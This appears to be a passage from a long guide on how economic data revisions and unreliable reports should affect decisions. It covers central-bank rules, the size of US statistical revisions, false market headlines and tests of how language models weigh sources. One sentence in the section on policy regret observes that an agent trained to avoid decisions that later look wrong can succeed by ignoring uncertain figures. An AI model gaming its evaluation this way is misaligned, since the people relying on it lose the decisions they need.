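Exchange rates and bond yields are harder to use as indicators, because they partly reflect what investors expect the central bank to conclude and do. Svensson and Woodford deal with this by subtracting the effect of the bank's own estimate from the indicator. A trading agent has a similar problem if the price it reads reflects the expected trades of other copies of the same model.

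### When other people anticipate the response

The stock example assumes that customers don't change their behaviour because of how the agent places orders, but a central bank can't assume the same of firms. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) show how Brainard's caution can fail in this case. If firms know that the bank will respond weakly to an inflationary shock, they expect higher inflation and raise their prices further. The bank also responds only partly to this extra inflation, so expectations rise again. It can end up making the large interest rate increase it had hoped to avoid, with inflation still above target.

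*Indeterminacy and Imperfect Information* (Lubik, Matthes and Mertens, 2022) makes a similar argument about filtering data. It starts from the *Taylor principle*, under which a central bank raises interest rates by more than one point for each point of inflation. In its simplest model, the interest rate equals a real return plus expected inflation. Suppose the bank raises rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and people come to believe for no good reason that inflation is one point higher. For that belief to be consistent with the bank's response, people must also expect inflation to be 1.5 points higher next period, then 2.25, and so on without limit. The model rules out such a path, so the belief can't take hold.

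Now suppose the bank sees only noisy inflation data and sensibly raises its estimate by half a point for each point of actual inflation. It still responds by 1.5 to its estimate, so it responds by only 0.75 to actual inflation. The expected path becomes 0.75, then 0.56, and shrinks toward zero, which means a groundless belief about inflation can now come true.

A stronger response to the estimate doesn't solve this. It makes inflation steadier, so noise accounts for more of the movement in the data, and the bank's estimate responds less to each new figure. In this model, however strongly the bank responds to its estimate, its response to actual inflation stays below one unless the data let the bank work out the real return exactly. The belief-driven swings are still limited, because large ones would stand out from the noise and the bank would respond to them. In a version where the bank knows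 the real return but measures inflation with error, their standard deviation is less than half that of the measurement error.

Lubik and Titcomb (2026) conclude in *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* that the bank can avoid self-fulfilling swings by responding to the raw data. But the appendix to Lubik and colleagues' article shows that this passes measurement error into policy, and that inflation then varies at least as much as in any of the outcomes possible with filtering. The argument therefore gives a central bank little reason to prefer raw data if it wants steady inflation, and no reason to take a first release at face value.

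The two sides also differ in what they assume the central bank and the public know. Svensson and Woodford assume that both have the same information. Lubik and colleagues assume that the public sees the economy accurately and the bank does not. They expect the problem to arise, however, whenever a policymaker can't fully observe private decisions that depend on expectations. They demonstrate the effect in simulated economies but don't estimate its size in a real one.

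Their mathematics can also apply outside central banking. For example, an AI system might release fuel from a national reserve when it estimates that there is a shortage. Drivers who fear a shortage fill their tanks, which can create one. They have little reason to hoard if they expect a prompt, large release, but hoarding makes sense if they know that the system discounts early reports and releases too little. The argument could apply here because the system is large enough to affect the outcome, drivers know how it responds and act in advance, and it can't directly measure how much they are hoarding.

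It doesn't apply to the factory's purchasing agent, because a storm closes the port regardless of what the agent believes or buys. It also doesn't apply when a large actor's response is hidden, or when other people have no reason to act in anticipation of that response. Thousands of copies of one purchasing agent are a harder case. A designer who looked at one copy at a time would miss that the copies together might move a market even though no single copy can, and that sellers might learn how the model responds.

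Even where the argument applies, the system doesn't need to distort its estimates. The designers of the fuel reserve could tie releases to the raw reports and accept that some releases would be unnecessary, while the system continued to publish its best estimate of the shortage.

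## Measurements of how official statistics are revised

Economists can tell whether a series has noise revisions or news revisions by comparing its first figures with the later ones. For US output growth, it has usually been right to give the first figure nearly full weight, with a wide range around it, but in some other countries it has been right to discount the first figure substantially. Some findings conflict, partly because the studies cover different periods and define the final figure differently.

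### The test on US output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, estimates each quarter's output several times. Mankiw and Shapiro compared five estimates of real growth in gross national product, then the headline measure of US output: one made 15 days before the quarter ended, three made 15, 45 and 75 days after it ended, and the figure as it stood in February 1985. Their sample ran from late 1975 to the end of 1982 and included 28 quarterly growth rates.

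Some of BEA's revisions to output come from changes in the definition of output rather than from better measurement. If BEA began to count unpaid housework, past figures would rise even if they had been accurate under the old definition. Mankiw and Shapiro excluded such revisions by using series that BEA kept on a single definition.

The test distinguishes noise from news by checking which figure the revision correlates with. A noise revision correlates only with the first figure, while a news revision correlates only with the final figure, which contains the new information.

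The results suggested that the revisions were news rather than noise. The largest revision, from the 75-day figure to the final one, had a correlation of 0.44 with final growth and close to zero with the 75-day figure. The standard deviations also fit this interpretation. At annual rates, growth had a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points in the 15-day figures and 4.6 in the final ones, and the revisions between them had a standard deviation of 2.2. If the revisions were pure news, their variance and that of the first figures would add up to the variance of the final figures, giving a final standard deviation of about 4.6 (the square root of 4.0² + 2.2²). If they were pure noise, the first figures would have had a standard deviation of about 5.1 rather than the observed 4.0.

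The regression of revisions on 15-day figures had a slope of −0.01, which implies a weight of 0.99 on the 15-day figure. But it used only 27 quarters, so the margin of error is about 0.2 either way. Pure noise of this size would have implied a weight of about 0.81, which is just inside that margin. The evidence against pure noise is therefore mainly the correlation between the revisions and the final figures, and a mixture of news and some noise would also fit.

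Mankiw and Shapiro considered their sample large enough to detect predictable revisions because some revisions had been predictable in the same number of quarters from an earlier period. That argument applies only to predictability as strong as in the earlier period. They suspected that converting old figures to newer definitions and prices had distorted the earlier results, but acknowledged that BEA's methods might have improved instead.

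Attempts to predict revisions from interest rates, stock returns and the time of year also failed. The estimate of real growth rose predictably between the 45-day and 75-day figures, by about 0.3 points on average, but the revision from either figure to the final one was not predictable.

### How the publisher's methods matter

BEA staff met to review and adjust the estimates before releasing them, which may explain why the errors behaved like those of a good forecast. Mankiw and Shapiro had found in earlier work with David Runkle that the Federal Reserve's first figures for the money stock behaved like noisy measurements. They suggested that because the Federal Reserve also controls the money supply, it may have been reluctant to let judgement influence its statistics.

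A total can also be more reliable than its parts, because errors in the parts can cancel when BEA adds them up. The economist Philip Howrey was able to predict revisions to inventory investment, which is one component of output. An agent that gives total output full weight therefore still needs to test the inventory figure separately.

### Why later studies found predictable revisions

Faust, Rogers and Wright (2005), in *News and noise in G-7 GDP announcements*, ran similar tests on all G-7 countries, using data from as early as 1965 up to 1997. They found that revisions were somewhat predictable in every country. In the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan, information available at the first announcement accounted for about half the variance of the revisions. The best predictor was the first figure itself. Extreme first figures tended to be revised towards the average, as expected if they contain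 noise.

Predicting half of that variance would have cut the typical error by about 29 per cent for anyone who already knew the relationship.

*Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) judged US statistics less favourably than Mankiw and Shapiro had. Across major series, the average revision was not zero, revisions were large compared with the original figures, and information available at the first release helped to predict them. In a 2005 draft, Aruoba also reported that professional forecasters ignored this predictability. If so, an agent can't assume that a published consensus forecast already accounts for it.

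Much of the disagreement about bias comes from sample size. In Mankiw and Shapiro's data, average real growth rose from 2.0 per cent in the 15-day figures to 2.4 per cent in the final ones. Chance could easily have produced the 0.4-point gap, because the data covered only 28 quarters and the revisions varied so much. Lubik and Titcomb found an average upward revision of 0.45 points between 1965 and 2025, which is statistically significant over about 240 quarters.

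Whether an agent should adjust a first release also depends on which later figure it needs. Lubik and Titcomb compare the first release with the final reported value, which includes the changes of method that BEA introduces about every five years. An agent that studies long-run growth might have reason to add 0.45 points for revisions, but an agent that will settle a contract on BEA's third estimate, published two months after the first, does not, because those revisions mostly come years later.

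### How large revisions are now

Lubik and Titcomb calculated the average revision and the spread of revisions for US GDP growth, payroll growth and PCE inflation, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer price inflation. The GDP and inflation figures are in percentage points at annual rates, and the payroll figures are in jobs per month.

| Series | Period | Average revision | Statistically different from zero? | Standard deviation |
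|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1965–1983 | +0.69 | Yes | 2.74 |
| Real GDP growth | 1983–2025 | +0.35 | Yes | 1.55 |
| PCE inflation | 1965–2000 | +0.07 | No | 0.89 |
| PCE inflation | 2000–2025 | +0.09 | No | 0.49 |
| Payroll growth | 1964–1983 | +35,700 | Yes | 116,300 |
| Payroll growth | 1983–2000 | +22,800 | Yes | 111,600 |
| Payroll growth | 2000–2025 | +800 | No | 106,000 |

Revisions to GDP and inflation have become much smaller, but revisions to payrolls have hardly shrunk. Only the first figures for GDP growth still have a clear bias, and correcting it helps little. Adding 0.35 percentage points to each first figure since 1983 would have reduced the typical error from 1.59 to 1.55 points, less than 3 per cent. For growth over a whole year, the error would fall by about 9 per cent if the quarterly revisions were independent, because random errors partly cancel over four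 quarters but a bias does not.

Biases can also disappear or reverse. First figures for inflation were too low by 0.22 points on average before 1983 and too high by 0.09 points between 1983 and 2000, although the second gap was not statistically significant. An agent that learned from payroll data before 2000 to add 22,800 jobs to each first figure would have overestimated by about 22,000 jobs a month since then.

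Lubik and Titcomb found little pattern in revisions in the year before each US recession, although some commentators expect first figures to look too good just before a recession.

### Payroll revisions that run in the same direction

Lubik and Titcomb also found that payroll revisions cluster, with a downward revision to one month tending to accompany downward revisions to neighbouring months. They conclude that payroll revisions are partly predictable, but this doesn't follow from the clustering alone. As Mankiw and Shapiro pointed out, final figures arrive long after the first ones. To use June's total revision to adjust July's first figure, an agent would need June's final figure, which isn't available yet.

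The benchmark procedure by itself creates clusters of revisions in the same direction. BLS (2025) reported that it had used tax records to lower its count of jobs in March 2024 by 598,000. Spread evenly over twelve consecutive months, that cut lowered job growth by about 50,000 in each month. The twelve revisions share a direction because they come from one correction, and the bureau published them all on the same day in February 2025.

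A better test is whether published revisions help to predict later ones. The economist William Nordhaus had found that forecasters in many fields correct their mistakes too gradually, so one revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Mankiw and Shapiro looked for this pattern at BEA. For each point BEA added to real growth between the 15-day and 45-day figures, the final figure was a further 0.82 points higher on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. An agent that follows payrolls could run the same test on archived vintages, for example by checking whether the latest cut to May's figure predicts how July's will be revised.

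### Benchmark revisions, and when they become predictable

The benchmark revision for March 2025 was larger than the one for March 2024. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put it at −862,000 before seasonal adjustment, which is equivalent to the seasonally adjusted −898,000 given earlier. The preliminary −79,000 for March 2026 is also unadjusted, so the comparable figures for March 2024, 2025 and 2026 are −598,000, −862,000 and −79,000. Lubik and Titcomb mention a benchmark cut of 500,000 in July 2025, but this doesn't match BLS's announcements of a 598,000 cut in February 2025 and a preliminary 911,000 cut that September.

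The preliminary announcement lets an agent adjust the published figure before the official revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its preliminary revision of −911,000 jobs for March 2025 five months before it changed the official series. Until then, the official series showed a figure that the bureau expected to cut, and the final cut differed from the preliminary one by only 49,000. The March 2026 revision was hard to predict in July 2026 but has been largely predictable since 28 August. The bureau will not apply it until February 2027, so until then an agent that needs the unadjusted job count for March 2026 should subtract 79,000 from the published figure.

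### The unemployment rate

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revises the seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, which is the rate news reports normally quote. According to its *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2025), BLS re-estimates the seasonal factors every year and revises the previous five years of adjusted data, so each figure generally goes through five revisions before it is final. The first revision is usually the largest and often indicates the direction of the later ones. Lubik and Titcomb give the unemployment rate as an example of a series that is never revised, but in the routine yearly update that is true only of the rate before seasonal adjustment.

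Revisions to the US unemployment rate are small. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the rate by 0.1 percentage points in four of the ten months it had published for 2025. A year earlier it had made changes of the same size in two of eleven months. A revision this small can still change what an agent with a fixed threshold does. The rate for May 2025 was revised from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent, so an agent instructed to act at 4.3 per cent would not act on the figure published in June 2025 but would act on the current one.

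The number of employed people, which comes from the same household survey, is less stable than the unemployment rate. BLS reported that the new population estimates it introduced in early 2026 lowered the number of employed people by 1.4 million but left the unemployment rate unchanged. The number of unemployed people hardly moved, and a cut of that size to a labour force of about 170 million was too small to change the rounded rate.

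### Which figures to discount

The table below gives starting points for an agent based on these measurements. Lubik and Titcomb report bias and spread but not the slope that determines the weight, so for inflation and payrolls a weight of 1 is a default until someone estimates the slope on recent vintages. Aruoba's results are a reason to estimate it.

| Figure | What past revisions looked like | How to treat the first figure |
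|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | Mostly news in 1976–1982; a small upward bias since 1983 | Weight close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points; add the bias only if the later overhauls matter to the decision |
| GDP growth in the UK, Italy and Japan | Extreme first figures moved back towards the average, in data up to 1997 | Discount, using a weight estimated from recent data |
| US PCE inflation | No clear bias since 2000 | Leave unchanged, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points |
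| US monthly payroll growth | No clear bias since 2000; revisions cluster | Leave unchanged, with a standard deviation of about 106,000 jobs |
| US payroll level after a preliminary benchmark | The bureau has announced the likely correction | Apply the preliminary correction |
| US unemployment rate | Changes of 0.1 points at most in the first revisions for 2024 and 2025 | Leave unchanged, but check decisions that depend on 0.1 points |

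### Predicting the next revision

The March 2026 benchmark shows how hard the next revision can be to predict. The three previous benchmark revisions were all downward, by 187,000, 598,000 and 862,000, so an agent that expected their average would have predicted a cut of 549,000. The median forecast of twenty economists was an increase of 183,000, according to 李 (2026), in *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人，远低于市场预期，劳动力市场降温幅度有限*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Berger also thought, the day before the announcement, that an increase was more likely than a cut. The preliminary revision was a cut of 79,000 (李, 2026).

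The preliminary revision in 2026 was −79,000. The average of past revisions missed it by 470,000 and the median economist's forecast by 262,000, while assuming no revision would have missed by only 79,000. That assumption would have missed by 862,000 the year before, so its success in 2026 is no reason to expect small revisions. The benchmark revisions from 2014 to 2024 ranged from −598,000 to +506,000, with three of the eleven upward, and the 2025 revision fell outside that range.

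The Bureau of Labor Statistics also changed its method in February 2026, when it began using each month's survey replies in its forecast of jobs at businesses that open or close. It had previously relied on past patterns for most of the year. First figures published since then are therefore produced differently from most of those in the revision record. Only one preliminary benchmark is available to judge the new method, and it covers a year that was mostly over when the change took effect.

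## What happened when policymakers and markets acted on first reports

The first official estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 1992 was 1.3 per cent a year, which suggested a weak recovery from recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised it to 4.1 per cent, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had to set interest rates using the first figure. *Data Revisions as Shocks* (Cotton, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2018) uses this example to show how far off a first estimate can be. Economists have studied the consequences of such errors by reconstructing what policymakers knew at the time, and by measuring how share prices moved after reports that turned out to be wrong.

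### An interest rate rule run on the data of the time

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Fed controls. The *Taylor rule* is

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

with the output gap measured as a percentage of potential output. The formula assumes an inflation target of 2 per cent and a normal interest rate of 2 per cent after inflation. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent below potential, the rule gives 6.5 per cent.

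Taylor's rule matched the Fed's actual rates from 1987 to 1992 surprisingly well, but he had tested it on figures as they stood in early 1993. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, repeated the calculation with the forecasts Fed staff had prepared for policy meetings at the time. The largest difference between the resulting recommendations and those based on 1994 data was almost 2 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the differences was 0.58 points.

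The rule's good fit largely disappeared with the data available at the time. The gap between the rate the rule prescribed and the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.68 points with those data, compared with 0.52 points with the 1994 data. The Fed's rate typically changed by only 0.54 points from one quarter to the next, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have done better than one who used the rule and the Fed's own forecasts.

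Revised data also misled some observers about the Fed's policy in 1992. On the later figures, the Fed kept its rate below the rule that year, so these observers concluded that it was helping an economy held back by financial problems. On the figures available in 1992, the rate was above the rule, because the recovery looked weaker then than it does now.

This exercise shows what the rule would have recommended, but not whether the economy would have done better if the Fed had followed it. To study that question, Orphanides turned to the 1970s, when the errors were much larger.

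### The misjudged slack of the 1970s

*Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) reports that from 1966 to mid-1979, official estimates put US output an average of 4.9 percentage points too low relative to potential. Forecasters were slow to recognise that productivity growth had slowed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so they overestimated how much the economy could produce. Errors in the published output figures also contributed, accounting for about 5 points of the misjudgement in 1975.

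Orphanides estimated that the Fed of that period raised its interest rate by 1.64 points for each point of expected inflation, and his results imply that it cut the rate by nearly 0.6 points for each point of apparent slack. Overestimating slack by 4.9 points would therefore have kept the rate about 2.8 points too low. Inflation would then have risen until the Fed's response to it made up the difference. Because each extra point of inflation raised the rate by only 0.64 points more than inflation, that would have taken about 4.4 extra points, leaving a Fed that aimed for 2 per cent inflation with more than 6. Under the weaker response to slack that Orphanides estimated for the years after 1979, the same error would have added only 1.7 points.

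The same error could also produce booms and recessions. According to later data, output had returned to its trend by early 1972, but the figures available at the time still showed slack, so the Fed kept policy loose. After inflation rose, the Fed tightened sharply in late 1973, when the economy was already overextended.

An agent that checked only how often its inputs were revised would have missed much of this problem. *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) considers a version of the rule that uses unemployment instead of output. Forecasts of unemployment were right on average, but the estimate of the *natural rate*, the level of unemployment consistent with stable inflation, was wrong. Nobody can observe the natural rate, and an illustrative estimate for the period put it more than a percentage point too low. In that version of the rule, underestimating the natural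 rate by one point has the same effect as raising the inflation target by three points.

### Rival explanations

Orphanides applied the Taylor rule to the data available in the 1970s and got roughly the interest rates that the Fed actually set. With revised data, the rule would have given much higher rates. He concluded that sensible policy had failed because of bad information.

Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler, and separately Taylor, blamed the policy itself. They argued that the Fed raised interest rates by less than expected inflation rose, so real borrowing costs fell as inflation rose. Clarida and his colleagues estimated that the Fed raised rates by 0.75 to 0.80 points for each one-point rise in inflation, about half of Orphanides' figure, but they used revised data.

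The disagreement depends on how perceived slack moved with inflation. In the figures of the time, slack seemed to grow as expected inflation rose, and the two pushed interest rates in opposite directions. Leaving perceived slack out of the equation therefore makes the Fed's response to inflation look weaker than it was. When Orphanides removed slack from his equation, the estimated response to inflation fell from 1.64 to 0.94. But because slack and expected inflation moved together, the data can't separate their effects precisely, and the standard errors are large.

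It is also uncertain how much slack the Fed's policymakers thought the economy had. Orphanides used official estimates and could not reconstruct how the policymakers' own view of the natural rate had changed. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) tested whether policy fitted a stabilising rule, using research on full employment published during the 1970s.

Other economists attribute the inflation mainly to bad luck, in the form of frequent large shocks, or to policymakers' belief that higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. *Indeterminacy and Learning* (Lubik and Matthes, 2016) models a central bank that learns how the economy works from figures it wrongly takes to be accurate. The bank chooses the policy it believes is best, but that policy is too weak to rule out self-fulfilling swings in inflation. When Lubik and Matthes gave the simulated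 bank accurate data, its policy remained too weak until well into the 1990s, longer than with the faulty data. The result depends on how they model the bank's learning, but it shows that better data alone might not have prevented the inflation.

### Responding less to a badly measured figure

*Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information* (Orphanides, 1998) tested how strongly a policymaker should respond to figures that contain errors. Orphanides built a small model of the US economy from data for 1980 to 1992 and gave the simulated policymaker figures with errors of realistic size. About 91 per cent of each error in the output gap remained after half a year, so an error took more than three years to shrink by half.

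The monetary policy rule that was best with accurate data seemed likely to produce much steadier output and inflation than the United States had actually had. With realistic errors in the data, the same rule did worse than the historical record. Rules designed for noisy data responded less, especially to the output gap, though responding a little was still better than not responding at all. The best of these rules did about as well as the Fed had.

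This result applies to rules that respond directly to the published figure. The reason for caution here is poor data, not uncertainty about the policy's effect, which was Brainard's reason. A policymaker who first filtered out the errors should have responded fully to the resulting estimate, as in Svensson and Woodford's example. In Orphanides' model, that approach did better than any of the simple rules.

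The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction, because the model has only two equations and leaves out the public's expectations. It also assumes that the policymaker knows how the economy works and how large the errors are, which nobody at the Fed knew in the 1970s.

### Decisions that look wrong later

In *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?*, a 2004 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Kozicki uses the term *policy regret* for cases where revised data suggest that a different action would have been better. Kozicki ran the Taylor rule on 13 vintages of data, from 1991 to 2003, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest recommendation for each quarter from late 1987 to 2001. The table shows how that difference changes with the measure of economic activity and how strongly the rule responds.

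| Version of the rule | Average difference (percentage points) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Output gap | 1.85 | 3.55 |
| Unemployment relative to its natural rate | 1.73 | 3.47 |
| Growth in output relative to potential | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| Growth in output at current prices, with a fixed target | 1.55 | 2.79 |
| Output gap, with twice the response | 2.27 | 4.58 |
| Output gap, moving a quarter of the way each time | 1.59 | 2.50 |

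These differences are large, since the Fed usually changes its rate by 0.25 or 0.5 percentage points at a meeting. But each one compares the two most extreme of up to 13 vintages, so a typical revision would make a smaller difference.

Replacing the output gap with an unemployment measure helped only a little. Revisions to the unemployment measure were less than a third as large as those to the output gap, but the rule responds to it three times as strongly. To judge which input is safer, an agent's designer should therefore multiply each input's typical revision by the strength of the agent's response to it.

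Kozicki measured how much the recommendations changed, not how much harm resulted. A decision can be the best one available when it is made and still look wrong after a revision. An agent trained to avoid decisions that later look wrong can succeed by ignoring uncertain figures altogether. Kozicki warns that ignoring the estimated output gap or the normal interest rate also appears to have drawbacks.

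### Whether wrong figures changed the economy

An over-optimistic first growth figure might raise growth by making businesses confident enough to invest more. Cotton and colleagues tested this by comparing the error in each quarter's first figure with growth in the next quarter. After they allowed for past growth, each point of over-optimism was associated with 0.30 points of extra growth, and professional forecasters raised their estimates by 0.37 points. These results seemed to suggest that confidence was driving the economy.

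The effect disappeared when Cotton and colleagues also controlled for consumption, investment and industrial production. The coefficients fell to −0.16 for growth and 0.06 for forecasts, and neither was statistically different from zero. They concluded that errors in first figures are not random, so comparing what happened after large and small errors doesn't show what the errors caused.

One reason is seasonal adjustment. When employment suddenly falls, the adjustment procedure at first treats the fall as a one-off and attributes part of it to the time of year, which makes the adjusted figure too high. If the next months are also weak, the procedure corrects the error. In simulations of a sharp fall, the first growth figure was too high by an average of 2.5 percentage points at an annual rate. The recession causes both the error and the weak growth that follows. The error is also partly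 predictable, so an agent that sees a sudden collapse in the raw data should suspect that the adjusted figure understates it. This is consistent with Lubik and Titcomb's finding of little pattern in the year before recessions, because the error arises during the fall itself.

Rules that are triggered automatically by first figures have the same problem. US states with high unemployment pay benefits for longer, so a state whose first figure is too high extends them by mistake. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Loukas Karabarbounis used such mistakes to estimate the effect of longer benefits. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics smooths state figures across neighbouring months, so a fall in unemployment also lowers the revised figures for earlier months and makes their first figures look too high. This makes the effect of longer benefits hard to measure.

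### Whether share prices anticipate revisions

Gilbert (2011), in *Information aggregation around macroeconomic announcements*, studied US share prices on the days when payrolls, GDP and industrial production figures were announced, and found that prices were related to how the figures were later revised. On days when the announced figure would later be revised up, prices tended to rise in expansions and fall in recessions.

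Gilbert's explanation is that investors collectively know things the statistical agency does not. In *The Paradox of Macroeconomic Announcements* (Gilbert, 2009), he gives the example of a steel manufacturer who knows his own order book and trades steel futures to protect his income. Thousands of such trades put information into prices before any agency has collected it. He also describes a rival theory, by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which investors give too much weight to published figures because they expect everyone else to do so. Prices would then contain less private information.

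The effect is too small to help an agent much with a single release. According to the Foster School of Business' *Market Knows Best*, a later revision of 100,000 jobs was associated with a change in the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, of $10 billion in expansions and $43 billion in recessions. The index was worth roughly $10 trillion when Gilbert did this work, so these changes are about 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. Shares often move by more than that in a day for other reasons.

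The agent would also need to know whether the economy was in recession. Orphanides points out that the recession ending in March 1991 was not officially declared over until December 1992. An agent that misjudged whether the economy was in recession would adjust the figure in the wrong direction.

The published revision can't have caused the price change, because it comes later, but that doesn't prove that investors spotted an error in the release. Share prices reflect expectations about the economy, and later economic data change the seasonal factors, which change the revised figure. So prices could be related to revisions even if no investor had thought about the quality of the first figure.

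### False and stale headlines

False headlines give cleaner evidence of cause and effect, because they contain no new facts and researchers can track prices by the minute. On 8 September 2008, an employee of an investment newsletter searched Google for news of a United Airlines bankruptcy and found a newspaper article about the company's 2002 bankruptcy filing, on a web page that did not show the article's date. The employee's firm posted the story on Bloomberg, a financial data service, and United's shares fell from $12 to as little as $3, according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008). Investors traded 54 million shares before Nasdaq halted trading.

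The shares fell within a few minutes and recovered most of the loss once the mistake became known, but they still closed 11.2 per cent down. In *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) estimated a plausible range for the price without the story, and the actual price was still below that range after three trading days. According to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, other large airlines' shares fell by 26 to 32 per cent at their lowest and closed 2.5 to 5.3 per cent down.

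The old article clearly caused the sudden fall. The lasting effect is less certain, because it depends on an estimated price and financial markets were turbulent that month. The story may also have reminded investors of real weaknesses at United. If so, part of the lasting fall came from investors changing their opinion of the company, not from a failure to correct the error.

Whether to sell on the story depended on the share price as well as the story's credibility. Suppose that United's shares were worth $12 if the story was false and nothing if it was true. Selling at $11 made sense if the holder thought the story at least about 8 per cent likely to be true, while selling at $3 required at least 75 per cent. An agent that reacted a few minutes late therefore needed much stronger evidence to sell than one that reacted at once, but it also had more time to check the article's date.

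On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, briefly losing some $136 billion of value, and recovered within minutes after the report was denied. The timing leaves little doubt that the false report caused the fall, but it doesn't show how many of the sellers were programs rather than people.

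On 7 April 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had announced that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett had not said this in the television interview that seems to have started the story. CNBC repeated the claim, and Reuters repeated CNBC's report, so readers saw several copies of one mistake. The S&P 500, down as much as 4.7 per cent that morning, rose to a gain of 3.4 per cent before the White House denied the report and prices fell back. Markets were already swinging widely that day, so the report may not account for the whole rise.

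Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index rose 9.5 per cent. Someone who had bought at the peak of the false rally and held would have been about 4 per cent ahead. That profit doesn't make the purchase a good decision, but an evaluation that scored agents only on returns would reward it.

### Programs that read wrongly tagged news

Unlike those episodes, *First to "Read" the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) separates the effect of automated readers from that of human ones. It studies RavenPack, a company that scans news articles and sends trading programs a score for how relevant each article is to a given company. Some of the scores were wrong. People reading an article see the same text whatever its score, so a difference in the market's response to correctly and incorrectly scored articles suggests that the programs caused it.

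Prices and trading volumes responded faster when RavenPack had marked an article as relevant. Wrong scores moved prices only slightly, and the market quickly reversed those changes. The scores also made it harder to trade shares without moving the price.

This is better evidence about automated readers than any single headline, because it covers many articles and compares similar ones. But it covers only small errors in actively traded shares, where other traders profit by correcting a wrong price. If a purchasing agent orders unneeded parts, there are no such traders to correct the mistake. The programs also relied on a score, whereas an agent built on a language model can read the article and check its date.

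### What waiting would have cost

These studies cover the harm from acting on an error in much more detail than the harm from waiting. The headlines became famous because they were false, and few people remember the traders who avoided a loss by selling within seconds of a true report. A designer who learned only from these cases would make an agent too slow to act.

To set a rule for waiting, a designer needs to know how often such reports are false and how much an early response gains when they are true, but none of the headline studies provides either number. If acting on a false headline costs 1 per cent of a portfolio and acting early on a true one saves 0.1 per cent, acting at once is worthwhile only if fewer than one headline in eleven is false. If acting early saves 1 per cent instead, it is worthwhile as long as fewer than half are false.

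Investors seem to value speed highly. Gilbert, with Chiara Scotti and Clara Vega of the Fed, studied which announcements move markets. He suggested in the Foster School of Business' *Influential Indicators* that investors may be rational to care little about precision. The Fed has to decide every few weeks without revised data, so investors who want to anticipate its decisions need the same early figures.

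The Fed could hardly have waited for better data in the 1970s, because the errors in its estimates of slack lasted for years and leaving the interest rate unchanged would also have been a decision. It could, however, have relied less on those estimates. A purchasing agent can often wait a day for confirmation. Its designer can measure what waiting costs by recording every urgent report, true or false, with the price when it appeared and the price when someone confirmed or denied it.

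## Experiments on how language models weigh unreliable reports

In experiments, the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Someone who does this would change their beliefs too much after hearing from a witness who is right 55 per cent of the time, and too little after hearing from one who is right 95 per cent of the time. Their beliefs usually move in the right direction, but the size of the change depends too little on how reliable the evidence is. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested language models for similar faults, mostly by asking for an answer or a probability rather than an action.

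### Stated accuracy

The most direct test is to tell a model how often a source is right. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Each model answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt described a predictor that is right with a given probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then named its pick. The researchers chose that pick regardless of whether it was correct. They sampled about 200 answers per question at each stated accuracy and compared them with answers given without a suggestion.

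Bayes' rule gives the right response. A predictor with accuracy r names the correct option with probability r and each of the three wrong options with probability (1 − r)/3, so its suggestion has a likelihood ratio of 3r/(1 − r). At 25 per cent accuracy, the predictor is only guessing, so the ratio is 1 and the suggestion should change nothing. Below 25 per cent, the suggestion should lower the option's probability.

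The table shows how often the models chose the suggested option. Without a suggestion, both chose it 49 per cent of the time. The Bayesian column is approximate and assumes that the models' starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues selected the questions to give roughly this spread.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
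| 0% | 0% | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | 22% | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| 75% | 82% | 73% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | 94% |
| 99% | 98% | 76% | 95% |

Gemma responded in nearly the same way to sources that are almost always wrong and sources that are almost always right. Like people, it trusted bad sources too much and good ones too little. Qwen trusted every source about as much as a very good one deserves, so its trust was close to correct for sources that were 95 per cent reliable and far too high for less reliable ones.

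Guo and colleagues measured the effect in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong. On this scale, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting belief. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should add 5.89 to the response. It added 1.46 for Qwen, about 25 per cent of the correct amount, and 0.40 for Gemma, about 7 per cent.

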